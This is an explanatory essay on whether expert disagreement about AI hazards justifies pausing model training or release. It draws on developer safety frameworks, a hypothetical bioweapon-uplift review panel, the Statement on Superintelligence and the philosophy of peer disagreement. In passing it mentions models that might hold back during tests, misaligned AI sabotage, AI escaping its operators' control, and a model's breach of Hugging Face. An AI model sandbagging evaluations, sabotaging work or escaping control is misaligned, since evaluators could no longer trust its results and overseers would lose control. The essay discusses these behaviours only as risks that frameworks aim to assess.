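# Expert disagreement about AI hazards as a reason to pause

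## What the experts disagree about and who decides

Before a large AI developer releases a new model, its staff and some outside specialists test whether the model could escape its operators' control or help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Sometimes the specialists look at the same results and disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then stop until they agree or somebody finds out who was right, or it could treat the disagreement as one more piece of information and go on deciding as before. Officials in environmental law and drug safety have long faced the same choice, since they often have to act before scientists agree. The choice became practical for AI from 2025, when developers began to report models in which they could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. In November 2026, reports described staff divided over further training.

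In this debate, a pause is a stop to a model's training, internal use or release that lasts until a stated condition is met. Without that condition, it is a cancellation or an open-ended delay. A developer can also stop one of these activities and continue the others. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says the company has paused internal training, and has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

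### AI in general, and one model

People use the phrase "expert disagreement about AI" for two different arguments. One is about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. The other is about whether a particular model, given its test results, is too dangerous to train further or to release.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the general argument by using several language models to break Lex Fridman's podcast interviews with scientists and technologists into chains of premises. They sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired the two groups, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other outright. These contradictions seldom came from premises about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is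 manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an odd sample of experts, and the method captures only the reasons that speakers express or imply, but the pattern is plausible.

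The dispute over whether AI will end in catastrophe applies equally to every model. If it were reason enough to stop work, work on all models would have to stop, and no test of any one model could end the pause. People's views on that question also don't predict very well how they will vote on a given release. Someone who expects AI to end badly may see no harm in a modest update to a chatbot, while someone who dismisses the risk of extinction may want to block a model that is unusually good at virology.

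### Four ways to say no

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model ready for release. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can "significantly help" someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon. The developer gave forty volunteers a laboratory planning task. Two of the twenty who worked alone produced a workable plan, as did four of the twenty who had access to the model. Ten reviewers read the file and answer only whether the developer should release the model. Six say yes and four say no.

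The epidemiologist and her colleagues disagree about how likely the harm is, and she says no because she thinks it is too likely. She puts the chance that the model contributes to a deadly attack within a year at 1 in 500, while they put it at 1 in 10,000. Her estimate is higher because she thinks the steps that remain after planning are easier than they do.

The statistician doesn't object to 1 in 10,000 as a guess, but he thinks the trial can't support it. Even if the model tripled the success rate, from one volunteer in ten to three in ten, a trial this small probably wouldn't show a statistically significant difference. Nobody has checked whether the model held back during the test, either. He would vote no even if he suspected the model was harmless, because he doesn't think the evidence shows that it is safe.

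The policy analyst trusts the trial and agrees with her colleagues on every number in the file, including the odds, but they disagree about what the threshold means. Volunteers with the model finished their plans in half the time, and she counts that as significant help. Her colleagues think "significant help" refers to whether an attempt succeeds.

The last expert, a former safety regulator, accepts the odds, the trial and his colleagues' reading of the policy. He calculates that a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people means a hundred expected deaths, among people whom nobody asked to accept the risk. His colleagues think the model's benefits to medicine outweigh this, so they disagree with him about how much risk is acceptable.

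These four votes look identical on the tally sheet. A two-month pause for a bigger trial might satisfy the statistician but probably wouldn't change the regulator's mind. The policy analyst needs a ruling on what a phrase means, which somebody could give in an afternoon. An executive who sees only the count doesn't know what a pause would be for.

Reviewers may not say whether they disagree about facts, wording or acceptable risk. In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found that speakers openly stated more than nine in ten of their factual claims and forecasts, but left 42.5% of their evaluations and 39.7% of their definitions unspoken. Reviewers filling in a form may be more explicit than podcast guests, but disputes over wording and acceptable risk are still the ones people are most likely to leave unstated while they argue about something else.

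A qualified expert has the training and the access to evidence needed to judge the particular hazard in dispute. The statistician is qualified to judge the trial but perhaps not pathogens. Scientific training probably confers no special standing on the regulator's question, because he and his colleagues already agree on the science. A disagreement is unresolved when qualified experts have seen the same evidence, heard one another's reasons and understood the question in the same way, but still give incompatible answers. Many disagreements don't meet this definition. If the analyst's colleagues had never noticed the second reading of "significantly help", the panel had a misunderstanding that a conversation could resolve.

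### Thresholds and rule-outs

The policy in the invented case contains a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists such thresholds first among the elements they share. Passing a threshold requires a stop only if the safeguards are missing.

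Developers have trouble saying exactly where a threshold lies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described as AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic reported that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI abilities improve or researchers' productivity, and it chose the first meaning. Under the original wording, two experts could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold, because the two meanings can imply very different gains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, gives an example in which developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in an ordinary year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would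 fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain, while doubling researchers' productivity need not produce a gain anywhere near that large.

A rule-out is a finding, backed by evidence, that a model is below a capability threshold. Developers usually reach it through a proxy. Testing whether a model could do a junior researcher's job for months is expensive, so the developer sets short tasks that any model capable of the job would pass. A model that fails them is below the threshold, but if it passes, the developer has learned little, because the model might be at the threshold or far below it.

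Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how the company turned to staff judgment when benchmarks could no longer settle whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had planned to rule this out on benchmarks alone, so Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could do the whole job, and Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Their agreement supports that judgment, but less strongly than 18 independent opinions would, because the respondents were colleagues.

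The weapons assessment was harder still. The threshold was help that would raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. In an expert trial, participants who used the model scored substantially higher than those who used earlier models, but their protocols still contained errors that made them unworkable. Anthropic ruled out that the model had reached the threshold, but admitted that the finding was "less clear" than it would like, largely because it had a limited understanding of such programmes and the people who run them. By February 2026 Anthropic was also describing the assessments needed to rule out the research threshold as "more subjective than we would like". When ruling out a threshold depends this much on judgement, qualified people are likely to disagree about it.

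A developer may have neither ruled out that its model has crossed a threshold nor established that it has. If doubt then counts against the model, one well-founded objection to the claim that it is below the threshold can bring the stronger safeguards into force, but if the developer doesn't have to act until somebody proves the danger, the same objection has no effect.

### Who decides at three developers

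Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's rules, the current version, effective July 8, 2026, the company's subject experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues comment on its weak points. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, who together make the final decision on the assessment and on any plans to train or release models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the management, receive the report and internal feedback afterwards. Their approval is needed only when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

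Employees who object are therefore heard, but they have no veto. Staff can also report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and Anthropic commits to investigating. But an employee who thinks the company followed every step and still reached the wrong answer has to rely on the round of comments. Outside reviewers have a stronger position in one respect, because they must state publicly whether they disagree with the report's key claims, and why. However, Anthropic requires a full external review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the executives may already have approved the report by then.

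Anthropic has changed its policy on models whose danger is in doubt. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, allowed it to deploy a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or one that had passed them with the stronger safeguards in place. A model close to a threshold, with experts disagreeing about whether it had crossed, did not obviously meet the first condition. Version 3.4 instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For sabotage by misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), the recommendation applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible, a condition that is easy to meet and so favours dissenters. But Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and does not commit to following them alone. It promises to delay as needed only if it has, or is about to have,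 a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it is ahead, though it may still pause at other times.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at "Critical" could open new routes and needs safeguards during development as well, regardless of release plans. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that this guidance goes to the company's leadership "for final decisions", so an objection from the group is only advice. By August 18, 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according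 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and again before release to the public, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the determinations.

OpenAI treated doubt about its Astra model as a reason for caution. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that test results and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical cyberattack abilities. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it still had only "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. By then it had made several changes to its safety practices, prompted by both the concern about Astra and another model's breach of the AI company Hugging Face. It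 concluded that Astra met the threshold only on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, after further evaluations and 25 days after its first announcement.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, 2026. The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It now also has lower Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to signal that a model may reach that level in the foreseeable future. Some of Google's response to doubt therefore comes before a model reaches a critical level.

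At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before broad deployment, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. An objector who persuades that body can presumably stop a release. The commentator frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the governance section thin and the whole framework dependent on internal judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) does at least treat the former regulator's question as a separate step, with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Doubt alone does not keep a model off the market. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on that model, thezvi notes that Google's assessment could not rule out various thresholds, yet Google was offering the model in its app and to outside developers.

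### What "reason in itself" can mean

Suppose the executive in the invented case knows that the experts split six to four but has not yet read their reasons. Asking whether disagreement is in itself a reason to pause means asking how that split alone should affect her decision.

The experts' disagreement might be enough reason to pause. On this reading, the decision-maker doesn't have to work out who is right. Qualified people have examined the model and cannot agree that it is safe, so the decision-maker pauses until the stated condition holds. But she does have to know how many experts must object to justify a pause.

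On a weaker reading, the disagreement is enough to require an answer from the developer. She may not release the model until the developer has addressed the specific point each of the four raised, for example by running a larger trial for the statistician and explaining to the regulator why the benefits justify the risk. This may delay release, but once the developer has replied adequately, work can go on even if the regulator is still unconvinced.

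The split might instead be evidence like any other. She might have put the chance that the model was past the threshold at 5% before the vote and 15% after seeing four noes. Whether she should pause then depends on how much harm a pause would do and how much a mistaken release would do. How far her estimate should move depends partly on whether the objectors are epistemic peers of those who voted yes, meaning equally well informed and equally able to judge. It also depends on what they were objecting to. The regulator accepts his colleagues' estimate, so his vote should not change hers. On this reading a split can even count in favour of release, as six yes votes would if she had expected all ten reviewers to vote no.

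## The view that unresolved disagreement is enough to pause

On this view, the executive in the invented case can decide from the tally alone. Four of her ten reviewers object, so she holds the model back.

The best-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Signatories want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

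### A ban that only agreement can lift

The signatories ask for the ban first and then set the conditions for ending it, so keeping it in place doesn't require them to persuade anyone that superintelligence is dangerous. If six in ten AI scientists came to believe that a company could build a superintelligence safely and four in ten did not, the ban would stand, just as it would if all of them expected disaster or nobody had studied the question. Disagreement among scientists is therefore enough to prolong the ban, and ending it would take public support as well as scientific agreement.

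Because the wording is "will be done safely", scientists would also have to agree on a prediction of how developers will behave. An expert who believes a safe method exists could still withhold agreement if they doubt that companies racing one another would stick to it.

The Statement's own website lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 134,015. The lower figure is safer to quote. Both are more than double the 31,810 listed in *FLI Open Letters* for the institute's 2023 letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

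Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the statement's launch on October 22. Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the research behind modern AI, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Few of the tens of thousands who signed can be experts on the hazard, so the total is better evidence of public support than of scientific consensus. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and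 controllable, though it was campaigning for that answer.

### The burden of proof

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, told Scripps News in *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* that he wants developers to show "someone who can say no" that they can control an AI system before they build it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, described the Statement in the press release as a requirement for adequate safety measures in a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. He said it is not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense.

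On this view, a developer that builds a hazardous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, so the developer must show them that the system is safe, rather than leaving them to show that it is dangerous. Most of them can't judge the technical evidence, so the developer has to convince experts who can. If qualified experts have seen the evidence, considered one another's arguments and still disagree, the developer has failed to convince a good part of the only people able to judge it. It must therefore pause, even if the doubters later turn out to be wrong.

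The statistician in the invented case votes no for exactly this reason. The epidemiologist's vote fits too, since the developer hasn't persuaded her that the steps after planning are hard. But the policy analyst and the former regulator already accept the evidence, so an executive who attributes all four votes to a lack of proof would be wrong about two of them.

A harder problem is who would announce that a consensus exists. The Statement doesn't specify who would do this or include a test for consensus. People who have tried to turn the idea into law have had to choose someone, and each time they have chosen officials. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). According to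 their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A board of AI experts would advise the regulator (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for halting the race to superintelligence, and its researchers have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give control to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China.

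In both schemes scientists advise and officials decide. The developer still bears the burden of proof, because it has to satisfy someone before it proceeds. But if an official may declare the matter settled over the objections of some of her advisers, a split among them gives her a reason to hesitate without requiring her to pause. Disagreement would be enough to require a pause only if the law also forbade her to approve anything that more than a certain share of her experts oppose.

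That share is hard to fix, because "broad" consensus falls short of unanimity by some unstated amount. The test also needs a threshold for how small a risk each expert must see before she counts as agreeing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% evidently put the chance lower or gave no such figure. If any chance under 10% counts as safe, the survey might show a majority for going ahead. But airlines wouldn't accept a 5% chance of disaster as safe, and a stricter threshold could turn the same survey into a large majority against.

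*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a commentary by thezvi, a signatory, includes a reply to complaints of vagueness from Max Tegmark, the institute's president. He points out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposes the Statement, replies that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Tegmark's point is a fair defence of a petition, which is meant to show how many people share a concern. It helps the executive much less, because she has to decide this week whether four noes out of ten are too many.

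Ball mainly objects to the condition that superintelligence be "proven safe" before it is built. He says he would have kept quiet about a demand never to build it, but he can't see how existing research could proceed under a ban with that condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, because he had taken the condition for a concession to people like Ball. The word "proven" is Ball's, and thezvi doesn't think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things, because not building it also has serious downsides. Developers could meet that standard, but experts who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

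### A field that grows what it can't explain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that specialists in a mature technical field don't disagree as much as AI experts do about how a machine will behave. They say roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. By contrast, of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work that set off modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence and Yann LeCun dismisses the danger.

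An immature field is normally a safe one. While physicists were still arguing over the basic properties of matter, they were far from building a nuclear bomb, because designing one requires understanding it in detail. But AI developers can make a model more powerful by training it on a larger scale, without learning how it works. An automated process, rather than a programmer, produces the model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, until the model performs well. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it will act in situations unlike its training.

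Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow nuclear bombs. Two-thirds of the most decorated scientists say that the devices may spread cancer among distant civilians, and the remaining third call this ridiculous. They argue that nobody would find this disagreement comforting, and that engineers "probably shouldn't be allowed" to keep growing larger bombs. The disagreement matters because it shows that people are scaling up something they don't understand.

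Yudkowsky and Soares write that expert disagreement doesn't establish their book's thesis, though it fits their picture of an early, alchemy-like field better than the picture of a mature one. They advise readers to judge both sides' arguments and treat explanations of the disagreement as an afterthought. By itself, their argument from disagreement gives a reason to worry, but their case for stopping depends on the rest of the book.

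The nuclear comparison is also loose. The hundred physicists are an estimate by Yudkowsky and Soares, not a survey result. They would have been agreeing about what happens when governments fire nuclear weapons at one another, whereas Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether a machine would escape its owners' control. A closer comparison would be with physicists' views on nuclear accidents, where the historical record might show less agreement.

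A more serious objection is that experts may agree about how a technology works now and still disagree about its future, as LeCun and Yampolskiy did in the podcast interviews. Specialists in settled fields disagree about forecasts too. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a mature science of AI would narrow the forecasts, just as engineers who understand loads and materials can predict how a longer bridge will behave before anyone builds it. That seems right, but then the developer should worry about the missing science, which would be missing even if every expert agreed that the next model was safe. The disagreement is still useful to an executive who can't inspect the science herself, because it is a visible symptom of the problem.

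If immaturity and dispute were enough to stop a technology, few technologies would have gone ahead. One reader of thezvi's post asks whether anything from fire to mobile phones had both scientific consensus and public support at the start. Probably very little did, and people learned to make steam boilers safer partly by seeing them burst. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because a failure could be irreversible. This defends the argument only for hazards where people might not be able to learn from a failure and try again, as they could with boilers, so an advocate has to show that AI poses such a hazard before citing disagreement as a reason to pause.

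### A small chance of a very large disaster

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, he points out that institutions already set the burden of proof according to how harmful a mistake would be. An emergency room sends many healthy people for heart tests to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to convict as few innocent ones as possible.

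Price bases his figure for AI on commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year give a rate of roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species. The number is only illustrative, partly because nobody knows what in AI development should count as one flight, but it shows how much certainty the optimists' case requires. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 10% and another at zero. A decision-maker who is 99% sure that the optimist is right still faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, ten thousand times Price's limit. To meet the limit, she would have to put the pessimist's chance of being right at one in a million. It is hard to be that sure that a qualified person is wrong, so the optimists need a far stronger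 case than the pessimists.

Price cites the space shuttle *Challenger* as a case in which managers dismissed a warning. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours that freezing temperatures could make the seals fail. Their managers at first recommended a delay but gave in to pressure from NASA officials, and the shuttle exploded after launch with seven people aboard. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked estimated the rate at about 1 in 100.

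The engineers proposed a true pause, to be lifted once the weather met their condition, which it would soon do. Waiting would have done little harm, and the people who wanted to wait had designed the part in question. Price notes that expertise was unusually clear-cut at Thiokol, and that the scientists now worried about AI are less directly linked to the technology they fear.

He also doesn't call for a pause. He was criticising a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, and he concludes that nobody should set the risk aside. A decision-maker can take the risk seriously by funding more tests, adding safeguards or releasing a model to a few users at a time. The case for a halt also needs the premise that nothing short of stopping would reduce the risk enough. Scher and colleagues supply this premise. They think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable,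 and that prevention is the only acceptable answer because nobody knows how to align an advanced AI with human values. But many of the experts who disagree with them reject that premise, so the disagreement can't establish it.

Price's rule also applies to the dangers of stopping. Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of their own treaty, including lost benefits, some risk of authoritarian rule, leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Someone who fears that a less careful developer would then reach superintelligence first is also worried about an unlikely but enormous disaster, which can't be ignored under Price's rule. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course carries the greater danger, including the danger of authoritarian rule.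 They may well be right, but their reply depends on comparing two uncertain disasters, and no longer on disagreement alone.

### From superintelligence to one model

Campaigners for the prohibition often say that it would not restrict today's AI. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the aim is to stop superintelligence while other AI development continues. thezvi reads the Statement as covering actions with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence, so it needn't slow anything for years if sceptics are right that superintelligence is far off. On this reading, the Statement would not call for the executive to hold back a model that might help someone plan a biological attack.

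The two questions are now closer together, however. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has written that "superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. If he is right, the next large training run might have a substantial chance of leading to superintelligence. Experts will disagree about that too. If their disagreement were enough to ban a model, the ban would cover every model that a qualified person suspected of leading to superintelligence. If it weren't enough, developers could keep building until the suspicion became common.

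Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by using a number that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular model. They would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Developers had already passed the upper limit with systems that almost nobody regards as close to superintelligence, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computing. People could keep using existing models, but the treaty would halt work on a great many harmless new ones. That goes much further than the Statement does on thezvi's reading.

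Price's argument is much weaker for the model in the invented case. His limit of 1 in 10 million for a disaster that could kill eight billion people equals an average of 800 deaths. An attack that kills a million people would reach the same average at a probability of 1 in 1,250. The epidemiologist's estimate of 1 in 500 is above that threshold, and her colleagues' estimate of 1 in 10,000 is below it. Price does not propose scaling the limit this way, and a limit ten times stricter would put both estimates above the threshold. But when extinction is at stake, almost any doubt from a qualified expert is enough to pause, so the decision-maker doesn't have to settle who is right, though she may have to when fewer lives are at risk.

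The burden of proof carries over better to this case, and some of its difficulties are smaller here. Nobody has to decide who belongs to the scientific community, because the executive has ten named reviewers. The question is narrow, the developer's own policy contains a threshold, and a larger trial could supply the evidence that the statistician finds missing. The executive still has to say in advance how many objections will stop the release. If one is enough, any single reviewer can stop it, and if she requires two, she has accepted that one expert's unresolved objection is not enough.

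## The view that disagreement is evidence to be weighed

If the executive in the invented case treats the four noes as evidence, she has to know how far they should move her estimate of the danger. Philosophers have argued about this since the early 2000s, usually in the simpler case where two people who know the same things disagree and neither is in charge.

### Two friends and a restaurant bill

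Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill evenly, with a 20% tip. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other is confident that it's $45. They have split many bills before, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has had more wine. Christensen thinks the first diner should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, and should probably end up considering the two answers about equally likely. He shouldn't conclude that everyone owes $44, which neither of them calculated.

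Conciliationism is the view that people should move their credence toward that of a peer who disagrees. Christensen applies it to weather forecasting as well as arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 55%, then learns that a former classmate with the same data and an equally good record puts it at 45%. Christensen thinks the forecaster should lower her figure.

Christensen also considers people who must act on a disputed belief. Two doctors examine a sick patient whose symptoms fit only two theories. One gives theory A a credence of 65% because he cares more about simplicity, while the other gives it 35% because she cares more about fit with the data. The treatment for theory A is excruciating, but if A is 65% likely, it offers the patient the better chance of survival. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't prescribe it while granting that the evidence supports his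 colleague's 35% just as well as his own 65%. On his view, the doctor must either think she has weighed the evidence badly or move his credence toward hers. Two reviewers who have read the same trial results and disagree about releasing an AI model face the same choice.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga defends a stricter version, the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion should count exactly as much as one's own. He imagines two friends who watch a long series of close horse races and compare their verdicts without ever learning the official results. Suppose that each time they disagreed, one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right. After enough disagreements, she could be almost certain that she was the better judge without having learned which horses won. Elga calls this absurd and concludes that she should have been only 50% confident each time.

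His argument depends on what he means by a peer. One friend counts the other as a peer on a question if, before considering it, she would expect them to be equally likely to be right if they disagreed about it. They needn't match in intelligence or knowledge. Regarding someone as a peer in this sense can be very different from ordinary respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes someone who thinks a friend is as likely as she is to judge correctly whether the climate is warming, but is 95% sure the friend would be wrong if the friend denied it. A review panel could likewise regard a member as an excellent scientist and still expect him to be wrong on the rare occasions when he objects alone.

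### Discounting a colleague because she disagrees

Christensen thinks people should explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. So the diner who got $43 shouldn't use his own answer to conclude that his friend, who got $45, made the mistake. He may discount her answer if she has been drinking or is a child still learning to add, because he could know those things without doing the sum.

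One forecaster might reply that he can follow his own reasoning but not the other's, so he has better grounds for trusting his own. Christensen answers that, before they calculate, both should agree that if they end up ten points apart, either is equally likely to have made the mistake. Both also know in advance that they will find their own reasoning convincing, so they learn nothing new about who made the mistake when they do.

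The rule forbids a common way of dismissing objectors on a review panel. The epidemiologist's colleagues may not dismiss her as an alarmist for thinking the later steps of an attack are easy, since that is the point in dispute. They could reasonably give her less weight if her earlier forecasts had been too high or if she had never worked in a laboratory. By the same rule, she may not dismiss her six colleagues as complacent for voting yes.

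The rule still lets people ignore some answers. In a variant of the story, the friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks the diner can keep almost all his confidence that she is wrong, because he has checked his answer against the total, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and has good reason to think she hasn't. Elga agrees for a different reason. Before the meal, the diner would have expected any answer that struck him as insane to be wrong, so he may discount this one. But if each friend finds the other's answer insane, and each was right in half of such past disagreements, Elga thinks the odds are even again. A reviewer who finds a colleague's estimate outlandish therefore has to ask how often estimates that struck her that way have turned out to be right.

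Elga's view doesn't always mean taking a simple average. If a friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, her opinion gets less weight. A person may also be a peer on one subject and an inferior on another, so on a safety panel the statistician's opinion should count for more on the trial and the epidemiologist's for more on pathogens.

### What the evidence itself supports

Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that, on the equal weight view, the original evidence makes no difference to what two people should believe once they disagree. Suppose they study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. On the equal weight view both should move to 0.5, and the same would be true if the evidence supported 0.8. Kelly finds it implausible that someone who read the evidence correctly should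 move as far as someone who misread it.

He also describes two people who both misread their evidence. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They compare their credences and settle on the average, 0.8. If the equal weight view is right, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of them, although neither had a good reason for a credence near it. Two overconfident reviewers could make their confidence reasonable in the same way, by averaging their estimates.

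Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, which says that people should take account of both the original evidence and their peers' opinions about it. He thinks that even a person who is right shouldn't simply ignore the others. In one of his examples, a mathematician correctly proves a conjecture and shows the proof to respected colleagues, making sure that they judge it independently. All of them tell her it fails. She should become less confident, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes she can't see. Her proof remains strong evidence, so one colleague's rejection should lower her confidence only a little. As more colleagues independently reject it, their opinions make up more of her total evidence and eventually outweigh the proof.

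Defenders of equal weight can answer the story of the two overconfident readers with the Stanford Encyclopedia's distinction between responding reasonably to new information and ending up with a reasonable belief. Each reader may have responded correctly to learning the other's credence and still hold a poor belief, because each started with one. This seems right, but it implies that the members of a panel can agree and all be wrong about the file in front of them, and that comparing their credences won't reveal the mistake. The practical advantage of Kelly's view is that reviewers who disagree have to return to the evidence, whereas a panel that strictly followed equal weight could get its answer from their credences alone.

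### Holding firm

On the steadfast view, a person may keep her belief when a peer disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia collects several arguments for this view. Peter van Inwagen suggested that she may have an insight she can't put into words, in which case her peer hasn't seen everything she has. Richard Foley and Ralph Wedgwood argued that people have to trust their own faculties to reason at all, and may keep trusting them when someone disagrees. Others hold that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence. If 0.7 and 0.65 are both reasonable given the evidence, two people who hold them can learn that they differ without either having a reason to think she made a mistake.

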